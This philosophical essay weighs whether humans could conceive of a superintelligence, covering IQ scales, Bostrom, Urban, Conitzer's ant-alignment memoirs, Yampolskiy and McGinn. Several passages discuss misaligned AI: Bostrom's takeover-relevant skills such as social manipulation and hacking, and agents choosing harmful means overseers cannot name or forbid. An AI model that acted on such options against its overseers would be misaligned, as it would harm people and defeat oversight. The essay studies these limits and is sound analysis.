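# Can Humans Conceive of a Superintelligence? The Argument That We Lack the Concepts, and the Reply That We Have Them

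## What is in dispute, and what would an IQ of 3,500 mean?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He leaves open what such a mind would run on and whether it would be conscious. A program that plays chess better than any human does not qualify, because it is smart only about chess.

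Most writing about superintelligence concerns what it would do to the people who built it. A more basic question is whether humans can form an adequate idea of such a mind. One view, the incapacity claim, is that humans lack the concepts or cognitive tools to model a superintelligence. The opposing view, the sufficiency claim, is that our existing concepts are enough to describe how a superintelligence would differ from us.

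Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, brought the incapacity claim to a wide audience in *The AI Revolution* (2015). He pictured species on a staircase of intelligence and placed a machine only two steps above humans. In a passage reproduced in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), he wrote that we could never comprehend what this machine does, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows the sufficiency claim in practice. It uses familiar concepts, such as speed and copying, to describe minds that think tens of thousands, millions or billions of times faster than humans, never sleep or eat, and make copies of themselves that trade experiences.

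The same page adds that all this comes before any improvement in the quality of the machine's thinking. Bostrom (2009) made the same distinction in a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, like his later book. He estimated that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. He called better architectures and learning algorithms "harder to predict", and thought they might matter more.

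Urban's passage is about comprehending what the machine does, and the website's is about stating how it differs from us, so the two do not quite contradict each other. Much of the dispute is like this, so it helps to distinguish between describing, predicting and understanding a mind. Describing a mind means stating how large the gap is between it and ours, and what kind of gap it is. Predicting it means forecasting its actions or their outcomes. Understanding it means grasping the content of its reasoning.

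A shopkeeper who hires an accountant may have the first of these without the other two. She knows that he finishes in an afternoon the tax return that used to take her three weekends, and that he makes fewer mistakes, and she could put figures on both. She could not have predicted which allowances he would claim, and when he explains his reasons, she stops following on the second page. Her description of the gap between them is still accurate. The sufficiency claim, as worded above, is only about describing, but people who call a superintelligence inconceivable often mean that we could not understand it.

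People who claim that humans cannot conceive of a superintelligence often describe it with a number. Someone might say, for example, that it would have an IQ of 3,500, where the average person has 100. We have to know what that number would mean before we can ask whether anyone can conceive of such an intelligence.

### How psychologists arrive at an IQ

An IQ test yields a raw score, roughly the number of correct answers, which means little until it is compared with other people's scores. Test makers therefore give the test to a large sample and rank the raw scores within each age group. They then convert each rank to the corresponding value on a normal curve (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115. Someone who outscores 98 percent of their age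 group gets an IQ of about 130, regardless of how many questions they answered correctly.

*Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples*, a simulation study, generated raw scores on a 31-item test for an imaginary population of 24 million, divided into 2,190 age groups of about 11,000 people each. It then ranked the scores within each group and converted the ranks to IQs. The best performer in a group ranks 1 in 11,000, which corresponds to an IQ in the high 150s on the normal curve, so even someone who answered every item correctly could not receive a higher IQ.

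*A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one method for diagnosing learning disabilities, places IQ scores "at best" on an ordinal scale and explains that such a scale gives only order and lacks additivity. On a scale with additivity, a ten-point difference represents the same difference in the underlying attribute anywhere on the scale. With IQ, the step from 100 to 110 may represent a larger or smaller difference in ability than the step from 140 to 150, so nobody can reach 3,500 by adding 3,400 equal points to 100.

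The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. Mineralogists rank minerals by which ones scratch which others, and diamond is at the top with a 10. A new substance that scratched diamond would rank above it, but calling the substance "Mohs 300" would add no information beyond that ranking.

### Working out 3,500

Applying the formula anyway puts a score of 3,500 at (3,500 − 100) / 15 = 226.7 standard deviations above the mean. For a value z this large, the share of a normal distribution above it is very nearly e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)), which here is about 1 in 10^11,159.

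For comparison, the highest scorer among the 8 billion people now alive would have an IQ of about 195. Adding everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, would raise the top score only to about 201. With as many test-takers as atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, the top score would be about 385.

Besides the shortage of people, IQ has a more basic problem, which is that the scale is built from ranks. A mind slightly better than every human on every item and a mind incomparably better than every human would both rank first, so they would get the same score. IQ therefore can't measure differences among minds that surpass every human, which is where superintelligence begins.

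The standard deviation of 15 points is itself a convention. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* includes a short history of the scale. William Stern, a German psychologist, coined "IQ" in 1912 for the quotient of a person's mental age and chronological age, and Lewis Terman of Stanford published a test that used it in 1916. Later test makers replaced the quotient with the normal curve, usually with a standard deviation of 15 but occasionally with 16 or 24. With a standard deviation of 24, an IQ of 3,500 is 141.7 standard deviations above the mean, and its rarity is about 1 in 10^4,361. Switching from 15 points to 24 therefore changes the supposed rarity by some 6,800 powers of ten without changing any fact about the mind being measured.

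Stern's quotient doesn't give an IQ of 3,500 a clear meaning either, although a quotient can be arbitrarily large. The ratio IQ is a person's mental age, the age at which the average person does as well on the test, divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old therefore has an IQ of 150. A score of 3,500 requires a mental age 35 times the actual one, which is 350 for a ten-year-old and 1,050 for a thirty-year-old. There is no average 350-year-old to compare anyone with, and the comparison would be of little use even if there were, because average scores stop rising early in adulthood. After that, additional years of mental age no longer correspond to additional ability.

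An infant a little over six months old who performed as well as the average eighteen-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 3,500. Such a child would be astonishing but easy to conceive of, since he or she would reason about as well as an ordinary eighteen-year-old. The quotient measures how early a person reaches ordinary adult ability, whereas a superintelligence by definition far exceeds that ability.

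So an IQ of 3,500 has no meaning as a measurement on either definition. People can use it only loosely, like "a million miles away," to express their belief that the gap is very large.

### Other four- and five-digit scores

Several similar figures have been published. Urban imagined a machine that reaches the level of a four-year-old, produces a grand unified theory of physics within the hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. The blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity’s final invention* quotes his next claims, that we can no more grasp such a mind than a bumblebee can grasp Keynesian economics, and that "we don't have a word for an IQ of 12,952". The two numbers are inconsistent. If IQ is read as a quotient, 12,952 is about 130 times the average, while a mind 170,000 times the average would score 17 million. The inconsistency hardly matters for Urban's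 purpose, which was to convey scale. It matters more that he said we lack a word just after describing the machine's first feat in terms any physicist would recognise. Lacking a word for a level of ability is much weaker evidence that we cannot conceive of such a mind than lacking a concept would be.

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, made a similar comparison at a trade show in 2017. According to Total Telecom, he contrasted the average person's IQ of 100 with the 10,000 he expected computers to reach within thirty years, which he called "beyond average people's comprehension". Fortune (2017) reported the same two numbers. But *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017), published by Fortune the same day, reported that Son forecast an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", which would be 100,000. Readers could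 easily miss this tenfold discrepancy because neither figure corresponds to anything they could check.

The physicist Stephen Hsu came closest to giving a four-digit IQ score a meaning. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he argues that perhaps 10,000 variants in human DNA each slightly raise or lower cognitive ability, and that about 100 extra favourable variants are worth one standard deviation, or 15 points. If engineers gave one person the favourable version of every variant, that person might be some 100 standard deviations above average, which is more than 1,000 IQ points. This figure comes from adding up the effects of genes, so it does not require the person to outrank an impossibly large number of test-takers.

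It depends on those effects continuing to add up far outside the observed range. Hsu's evidence that they might comes from agriculture. Breeders have moved some populations of plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. But a chicken can be weighed in grams without reference to other chickens, and IQ has no such absolute unit. Hsu himself doubted that IQ scores "have any meaning in this range", though he listed abilities such a person might have, including near-perfect recall, visualising shapes in higher dimensions, and following several trains of thought at once. An IQ of 3,500 is more than twice as far from the average as his genetic maximum.

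### Bostrom's IQ of 6,455

Bostrom mentioned a number of this kind only to reject it. He wrote that IQ scores are informative only so far as we know how they correlate with practical outcomes, though it would be convenient to express the calibre of any mind in such a familiar metric. We know some of these correlations for humans. People who score 130 are more likely than people who score 90 to excel in school and do well in demanding jobs. The relationship also holds near the top of the range. Hsu cites a study that followed children who scored in the top one percent on tests taken before age 13. The highest-scoring fifth of that group were 18 times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to earn a doctorate in science or mathematics.

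Bostrom then supposed that somebody established that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. In that case, he argued, "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." It might not even match a normal adult in general intelligence, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else.

His worry has a basis in how human abilities are correlated. A survey of more than 100,000 American ninth-graders, which Hsu also describes, found that pupils who were good at mathematics tended to be good at verbal and spatial tasks as well. This correlation lets one number summarise a person's abilities fairly well, but a machine need not share it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that excellent performance on an IQ test does not warrant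 assuming broad capacities beyond it.

An AI's test score can also rise without its intelligence rising, because its training data may include material related to the test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents, only one of which has seen such material. That agent may score higher even if the other is superior in its remaining abilities.

One response is to build a better measure. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* calls human tests "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a learning algorithm, and proposes a mathematical definition intended to cover any machine. Bostrom thought such work might be useful to science but doubted it would serve his own purpose, because even with a sound superhuman score, we would not know what the system could achieve in the world.

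Both sides can find support in this passage. A defender of the incapacity claim can point out that Bostrom, a careful writer on the subject, tried a familiar measure, IQ, and found that he still had no idea what the machine could do. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom wrote that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to form an intuitive sense of a superintelligence's aptitudes. He also suggested that the gap between such a machine and us may be more like the gap between an average human and a beetle than the gap between a genius and an average human.

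But the problem Bostrom identified is with IQ as a measure. An IQ of 6,455 would be equally uninformative about a simple puzzle-solving program that nobody finds hard to conceive of. Bostrom still described superintelligence, but he replaced the score with a list of six tasks: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economically productive work. He then characterised hypothetical systems by whether they had the skills to succeed at each. People and organisations already do all of these, so a reader needs no new concept to follow the list. The list doesn't explain how a superintelligence would think, so it is a description without understanding, but Bostrom was able to develop a detailed takeover scenario from it.

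The harder problem for the sufficiency claim is that the list may be incomplete. Bostrom chose tasks that humans recognise as important. He also allowed for "talents that no actual human possesses", which would greatly improve a system's performance even if it had no more computing power than a brain. If such talents exist, their effects might still fall under one of his six headings, as better plans or faster research. If a talent's effects fell under none of them, it would be missing from the list, and the people who drew up the list could not notice the omission.

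## Why might a far greater mind be beyond our concepts?

Defenders of the incapacity claim think that much of what matters about a superintelligence would be missing from any list like Bostrom's. Their case, put as strongly as possible, has four premises:

1. Some minds cannot form concepts that other minds use, and no explanation can give them those concepts.
2. A superintelligence would use concepts that no human could form.
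3. What it was able to do, and what it chose to do, would depend on those concepts.
4. Nobody can model a mind without having the concepts on which its choices depend.

Conclusion: humans cannot model a superintelligence.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, since a chimpanzee has no concept of a mortgage and nobody could give it one. Premise 3 is plausible if premise 2 is true, because what people can do depends heavily on the ideas they have. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is also the hardest to support directly, because no human can give an example of a concept that humans cannot form.

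Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because "model" could mean describe, predict or understand. Understanding a mind's reasoning does require its concepts. But the shopkeeper described her accountant accurately without following his reasons, so even if premise 2 were proved, we might still be able to describe a superintelligence.

### Chimps, ants and the staircase

Urban supports premise 2 with an analogy. A chimp can become familiar with humans and skyscrapers, he wrote, but it will never understand that humans built the skyscrapers. To the chimp, anything that huge is part of nature, so it can't even realise that anyone could build one. Urban attributed this to a small difference in the quality of intelligence, and he reasoned that a machine the same distance above us would leave us in the chimp's position. For machines further up the staircase, he compared us to ants instead. In the passage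 that Mike Industries reproduced, a machine on the second-highest step could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knows, without success.

The chimp in the example does not feel that it is missing something when it looks at the skyscraper. If humans lacked important concepts, we might not feel it either, so our sense that we can broadly understand the world is poor evidence against premise 2.

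The analogy is incomplete as an argument that we actually lack such concepts. Chimps and ants have no language, writing or science. A chimp cannot understand an explanation of steel frames because it cannot follow the sentences. A person who fails to follow an explanation can ask what a word means, take notes, return after ten years of study, or divide the problem among a hundred colleagues. The chimp's failure is evidence about minds without these tools. Applying it to humans requires assuming that the tools would not help us understand a superintelligence, which is what the analogy was supposed to show.

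People sometimes say "we don't trade with ants" to suggest that a powerful AI would have no reason to trade with us. In *We don't trade with ants*, a post for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. She estimates that feeding a colony of a million ants would cost about $3 a day in sugar, and supposes they would work for $5. Meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a dead bandicoot, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could clean that floor for $5 a day. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay, whereas AI systems can communicate with us.

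Grace also considers the objection that a machine might be so far above us that we could not conceive of most of its concepts. She answers that productive trade needs only a few shared concepts. Both sides would gain if we could just tell ants to go elsewhere or be killed. This is a good reply about trade, but it does not refute premise 2, because two parties can trade while one understands very little of what the other is doing. Grace also allows that ants may lack more than language, since they may not have the concepts and memory needed to keep an agreement. If so, their lack of language is partly a result of their limited minds, and a defender of the incapacity claim can say that we might be limited in some other way.

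That defender can also point out that chimps could make the same reply about ants. Chimps have real advantages over ants, since they use tools and learn from one another, but they still can't understand skyscrapers. Likewise, our having language doesn't show that we need no further tool for thought. The reply from language would be decisive only if language, or something that comes with it, lets us understand every idea. The physicist David Deutsch argues for such a view, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, doubts for a related reason that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

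The staircase also assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. Such a machine would be many steps above us in some respects and below us in others, so placing it "two steps up" would not show which of its abilities we could understand.

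### Memoirs of humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses the ant comparison for a different purpose. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Most alignment research is about how to make an AI follow its instructions. Conitzer assumes this is solved and asks what instructions we could sensibly give to a mind with options we have never imagined. Because he is human, he cannot illustrate such options directly, so he imagines that ants once aligned humans with the ants' interests. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe the results. Success is always judged by what the ants would want by their own concepts.

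In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, drop them next to colonies one at a time, and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but the arrangement maximises their satisfaction on average. AI researchers know the general problem well, and their standard example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Conitzer points out that anyone could have foreseen that outcome. The ants, however, could not have foreseen the anteater farms or understood an explanation of them afterwards. They also could not have written a rule against the farms, because they lacked the concepts needed to state it.

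An obvious precaution is to permit only actions that the ants can recognise. In another memoir, humans are under this restriction when a deadly fungus arrives. Having studied disease, they identify the fungus, steer infected ants away from the colony and keep healthy ants away from them. These actions are allowed because an ant can recognise being redirected. But the rules forbid an antifungal drug, because it is beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. The restriction may prevent the farms, but it also prevents most of the help that made the humans useful.

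The ants might instead protect a few things absolutely and leave the rest to the humans. But anyone who fixes their most important concepts in advance also locks in the mistakes and omissions in them. In the memoir about this policy, nobody may alter the sacred Ant Hill. Laboratories full of human scientists cover Mars, and humanity is spreading through the galaxy to guard the ants against meteorites, volcanoes and eventually the ageing of the sun. The ants stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. Perhaps they would have liked to live on other planets in slightly modified hills, but their instruction rules that out.

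In the last memoir, the humans try the most flexible approach, which is to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up asking the ants and interprets their behaviour instead. It has decided, despite disagreement among its members, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop more quickly. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature. If the Council settled on maximising the ants' pleasure, that decision would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

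These stories support premise 3, that an agent's options can depend on concepts its overseers lack, and they show how much that would matter to anyone giving the agent instructions. They do not support premise 2, because Conitzer assumes that the AI is to us roughly what we are to ants. He acknowledges that critics might question this comparison.

The ants' lack of language also matters. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If he is right, the ants' project would fail for a reason that does not apply to us. People can also ask for an outcome without naming the means. "Stop people dying of infections" covers drugs that nobody has invented, while the ants had no way to ask for an antifungal. Such an instruction would have saved the colonies, but it leaves the choice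 of means to the machine, and the anteater farms were one such choice. Language therefore removes some of the ants' difficulties, but it does not solve the problem of forbidding what we cannot name.

### The milder machines that researchers may have in mind

Conitzer wonders why talented people work on methods that his memoirs make look inadequate, and suggests that many of them implicitly have a more modest kind of AI in mind. One possibility is a machine that is vastly faster than us or better at engineering but still understands the world less well in some ways. It might, for instance, suddenly release an organism that kills everyone. Another is a shallow imitator, about as capable as a human but with advantages of speed and scale, which occasionally makes an odd mistake that shows how little it understood. A third is a machine that is not superintelligent but can build one that is. It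 would probably know no better than we do how things look to its successor.

He also describes a machine that surpasses us intellectually in every way but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but, having spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, does not know what it is like to see red. In this case, humans would know something that the superior mind could not.

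None of these cases requires premise 2. We can already describe an engineer who works a thousand times faster than others, or an imitator who makes strange mistakes, and both could be extremely dangerous. Conitzer thinks the special-abilities case could arise before anyone can build a true superintelligence.

The remaining possibility on his list, which he calls "not much further to go", contradicts premise 2 outright. On this view, an AI might understand every subject at about the level a very talented person could barely reach in one subject after a lifetime of study, or that a few generations of people could reach by working together. We would be clearly inferior, but with enough effort and help we could still follow its decisions and have a useful say in them.

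Conitzer considers two reasons for believing this. The first is that human intelligence is already close to a peak, so a machine designed along similar lines could be only a little more intelligent. He finds this implausible because it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had come close to the maximum in the short time our species has existed.

The second is that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, let humans go on learning without limit. He takes this more seriously, but says it holds only if our present brains can in principle learn everything of significance, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He offers quantum physics as some evidence against it, writing that we seem to have made little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of the theory in the century since physicists developed it.

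The quantum example gives Conitzer only limited support. Physicists lack an intuitive picture of what happens inside an atom, but they can state the theory exactly, teach it to undergraduates and use it to make some of the most accurate predictions in science. If a superintelligence were to us as quantum mechanics is to physicists, we could describe it and predict much of its behaviour, and we would lack only an intuitive understanding of it. Conitzer's more general point still holds, since the fact that humans have mastered every idea they have mastered is not evidence about whether they could master the rest.

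### Explanations too complex to follow

The comparisons with animals do not explain how a person who can read and ask questions might still fail to follow an explanation. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, offers an account that does not rely on animals. He defines incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions an intelligent system makes. He does not claim that this applies to all of the system's decisions.

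Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. The network multiplies these facts by learned weights, combines them over several layers and approves or rejects the loan. A full list of the facts and weights would be an accurate explanation, but it would be a copy of the network and wouldn't help anyone understand the decision. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would omit the other 98, without which the decision could have gone the other way. Yampolskiy concludes that accuracy and comprehensibility trade off against each other.

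To show that the problem is not only practical, he treats explanation as compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string and still allow each original to be recovered. Fewer than 1 in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. He infers that some decisions have no exact explanation shorter than the model itself. A machine could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but it would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

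This shows that incompressible strings exist, but not that any important decision resembles one. Most strings have no short description because they are random, and a competent machine's decisions are not random. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a chess program's queen sacrifice, which has a good explanation because the program can show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves.

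Yampolskiy also sets a very demanding standard, which is complete understanding with 100 percent accuracy. By that standard, nobody understands a litre of boiling water, which contains some 10^25 molecules, each with its own position and speed. Yet physicists understand boiling well by ignoring nearly all of that detail. Yampolskiy accepts that his result covers far more than superintelligence. He notes that people cannot explain how they recognise faces, and suggests that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex intelligences. So it applies to other people too, and we still form an adequate idea of them.

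The larger difficulty for the incapacity claim is that an explanation can be too long for us to follow without containing any concept we lack. The lender's network works by ordinary arithmetic. A patient clerk could check any step, but there are too many to check them all. Yampolskiy grants that, given infinite time, humans would in theory belong to the same class of computing device as the machines. He thinks that limited time and a short-term memory of about seven items put them in a lower class in practice. That is a serious limit on understanding, but premise 2 requires an idea that we could not form even with enough time.

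Yampolskiy writes that "we are simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts," and predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. His evidence is that harder subjects attract people with higher test scores. Prospective graduate students in mathematics, for example, average 163 on the quantitative part of an American entrance exam, while those in history average 148. This shows that people differ in what they choose to study, and perhaps in what they learn easily, but not that any concept requires an IQ of 250. An IQ score describes a person's rank among other people, and a score of 250 would describe a rank among more people than have ever lived.

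### What Charlesworth's theorem shows

Yampolskiy also cites the Comprehensibility Theorem of the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth. It concerns halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop only if it finds one. Proving that this program never stops is equivalent to proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

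Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, states the result for any agent A, such as a person, a robot or a whole team, and any software S that tries to settle halting problems. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's own capability for solving halting problems. These facts include, for every possible program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it.

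The proof uses a program that asks S whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, the program waits forever. Either way, S fails to give the correct answer. An agent that can deduce how S behaves can therefore beat S on at least one problem, because it can work out whether the program stops and prove that S does not give that answer.

The theorem implies that if some software matches A on every halting problem, A cannot make all of those deductions about it. This limit would apply to humans facing a superintelligence that equalled or surpassed them on all such problems. It does not depend on one mind being far above another, because it would also apply to humans facing software exactly as capable as themselves, or to a superintelligence examining a copy of itself.

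Charlesworth says his theorem restricts only what he calls deductive self-comprehensibility and does not show that human-level AI is impossible. An earlier statement of the theorem used the word "understand", but he removed it for clarity because the proof is entirely about deductions. Extending the result from deduction to understanding requires a thesis he takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that nobody fully understands a phenomenon unless they can make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Most people who understand a friend or a thunderstorm would not meet that standard. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true.

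In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) adopts Knuth's criterion and uses a later theorem to argue that either human cognition is not a computation or it has a "blind spot" about itself, or both. He also warns against a popular argument that applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, to human minds. The theorem would limit human minds directly only if humans reasoned solely by formal rules and never contradicted themselves, and experiments show that neither is true.

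Neither of Charlesworth's papers gives an example of a concept that humans lack. Anyone who followed the last few paragraphs has the concepts needed to state what the agent cannot deduce. The agent lacks a proof, but people understand many statements that they have not proved.

### Does the claim refute itself?

Yampolskiy's acknowledgments include the joke that his subject is "accurately explained and completely comprehensible". A critic could turn the joke into an objection. Anyone who says that a superintelligence is beyond all our concepts applies several of them to it, including "mind", "greater" and "beyond". If the claim is true, we should not be able to state it.

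Reasoning about human limits can go wrong in this way. Charlesworth uses the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true" to show why vague notions such as "correctly prove" are unsafe in arguments of this kind. It seems easy to show that the sentence is true, since if it were false, some human could correctly prove it, and then it would be true. But anyone who reasons like this appears to have proved the sentence, which makes it false.

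The objection succeeds against anyone who holds that nothing we say about a superintelligence could be true, because that claim would itself have to be true of a superintelligence. But few people need a claim that strong. Premise 2 says only that a superintelligence would use some concepts that no human could form, and we can know that such concepts exist without knowing what they are.

Charlesworth mentions in passing a number that Knuth called "so large as to be beyond human comprehension". It is written 10↑↑↑↑3, where one arrow means raising to a power, two arrows mean a tower of powers, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. Nobody can picture a number that large, and its digits would not fit in the universe. But we know that it ends in a zero and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, because it is a power of ten. These facts are easy to prove, but they don't bring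 anyone closer to grasping how big the number is.

Colour vision is a closer parallel to a concept we could never form than the number is, because the number is at least made from familiar operations. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green gives a bag of wool to a dozen strangers, one after another, and asks each to sort it by colour. The wool all looks the same colour to him, but every stranger sorts it into the same two piles. He can conclude that the wool differs in some way he cannot see. He can count the piles and measure how well the strangers agree, but he still does not know what red looks like to them.

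His case also shows what evidence for premise 2 might look like. He could infer the missing colour without seeing it, because other people behaved in ways he could check and could not otherwise explain. Urban and Conitzer cannot yet point to anything like this for a superintelligence, so they have to argue by analogy with chimps and ants.

So the incapacity claim avoids refuting itself, but only by allowing that we can say true things about a superintelligence, including that it would have concepts we lack. This concedes much of the sufficiency claim's point about describing such a mind. Defenders of the incapacity claim can reply that such a description may have little practical use. Suppose somebody warned Conitzer's ants that humans would have options no ant could conceive of. The warning would be true and might persuade the ants not to put humans in charge of their safety, but it would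 not help them write a rule against anteater farms.

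## Are there ideas that no human could grasp?

Philosophers were debating the second premise decades before Urban drew his staircase. They asked whether there are truths about the world that humans could never grasp, regardless of whether any other mind could.

The philosopher McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, named this kind of limit cognitive closure. On his definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp the property or understand the theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but a person who has never heard of electrons is not, because she could take a physics course.

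Cognitive closure requires a limit in the thinker. Vlerick and Boudry, who reject McGinn's argument, illustrate this in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) with whatever lies beyond the edge of the visible universe. Nobody can observe it, but an alien with a far better mind could not observe it from here either, so this is not closure. They add that closure has to hold in principle, so a question that people never answer because they run out of time, money or interest does not count.

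McGinn credits two earlier writers with similar views. The linguist Noam Chomsky divided the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote of "epistemic boundedness", meaning that the structure of a mind limits what it can know. McGinn's definition is the easiest of the three to test on an example because it relates a type of mind to a particular property or theory, while Chomsky's terms classify only questions and Fodor's describes only minds.

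### From monkeys to people

McGinn expects closure in humans on biological grounds. Minds, he wrote, come in different shapes and sizes, just as bodies do. A monkey can grasp things a rat cannot, and a human can grasp things a monkey cannot. No species perceives every property of things, and the parts of the spectrum we cannot see are as real as the parts we can. It would be odd if the pattern stopped with us. McGinn thinks only dogmatism could lead someone to claim that our species, at its present stage of evolution, can know everything, and he asks the reader to imagine the same claim made for Cro-Magnons.

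That last comparison does not help him much. Cro-Magnons belonged to our own species, and a Cro-Magnon baby brought up in modern Oxford would probably learn physics as well as the other children. Cro-Magnons lacked the concept of an electron because nobody had yet done the work that leads to it.

McGinn makes his point better by imagining a mind that works the way the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea a copy of some sense impression. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people. But a "Humean mind" could never form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It could observe that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer, which involves molecules.

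McGinn believes humans are in this position with respect to consciousness. We know that brains produce experiences, but not how. He argues that introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Looking at a brain shows us an object in space with a shape, a colour and a texture, and no property of that sort seems able to explain why we experience anything. He argues that we can't infer the explanation either. People often form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as when they formed the concept of a molecule by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects. But extending what we observe in a brain only gives us more spatial properties, which are just as unhelpful. McGinn concludes that the property linking brain and experience exists and is entirely natural, but that we can never form a concept of it.

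If McGinn is right, humans lack at least one important concept, but a superintelligence might lack it too. He says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help. Our descendants could grow enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. On his account, whether a mind is closed to an idea depends on what kind of mind it is and hardly at all on how powerful it is, so a fairly dull mind of another kind might easily grasp ideas that are closed to us.

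McGinn also allows that no possible mind could solve the problem of consciousness. He calls this absolute closure, and contrasts it with relative closure, as when armadillos cannot do arithmetic but other animals can. He leaves the matter open, but says he would not be surprised if the closure were absolute. In that case a superintelligence could not solve the problem either. The incapacity claim requires relative closure, because it is about concepts that the machine has and we lack.

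In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought that our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception that we could never have a true science of matter or find out what solidity ultimately is. McGinn himself cites this case and accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong. The precedent is discouraging for McGinn's argument about consciousness, because Locke reasoned in a similar way, from the limits of the senses to the limits of science.

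### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel defends the possibility of closure without naming anything that we are closed to. He argues against the view that whatever exists must be possibly conceivable by us. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) explains that "possibly" includes what a person could learn to conceive of. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it today, but she could learn, so snow is possibly conceivable by her. "Us" covers people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. A concept that someone could form only with a vastly improved brain would therefore not count as possibly conceivable by us.

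Nagel begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. Even with teaching, they can never form some of the concepts that other adults use, including many in mathematics. Other adults can still state truths with those concepts, and the things those truths are about don't depend on whether these people can state them. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. They might state truths using concepts that we could never form, and the things those truths are about wouldn't depend on whether we could state them. So there could be things that humans cannot conceive of.

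Nagel's analogy is better than Urban's because the reply from language does not work against it. Nagel's nine-year-olds talk, read, go to school and ask what words mean, yet some ideas remain out of their reach. Having a language therefore does not guarantee that one can grasp every idea someone else can express.

It is less clear what the nine-year-olds lack. They may be unable to form a concept at all, or they may form each part of it but forget the first part before they reach the last. In the second case the obstacle is memory and stamina, and if Deutsch's argument from universality is sound, every human limit is of that kind. McGinn's reply is that some of the concepts we lack are not complicated. He thinks we cannot conceive of what echolocation is like for a bat, although the experience may be as simple as seeing red. More memory would not give us that concept. But this example concerns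 what an experience feels like, and a machine's plans might not involve any such feeling.

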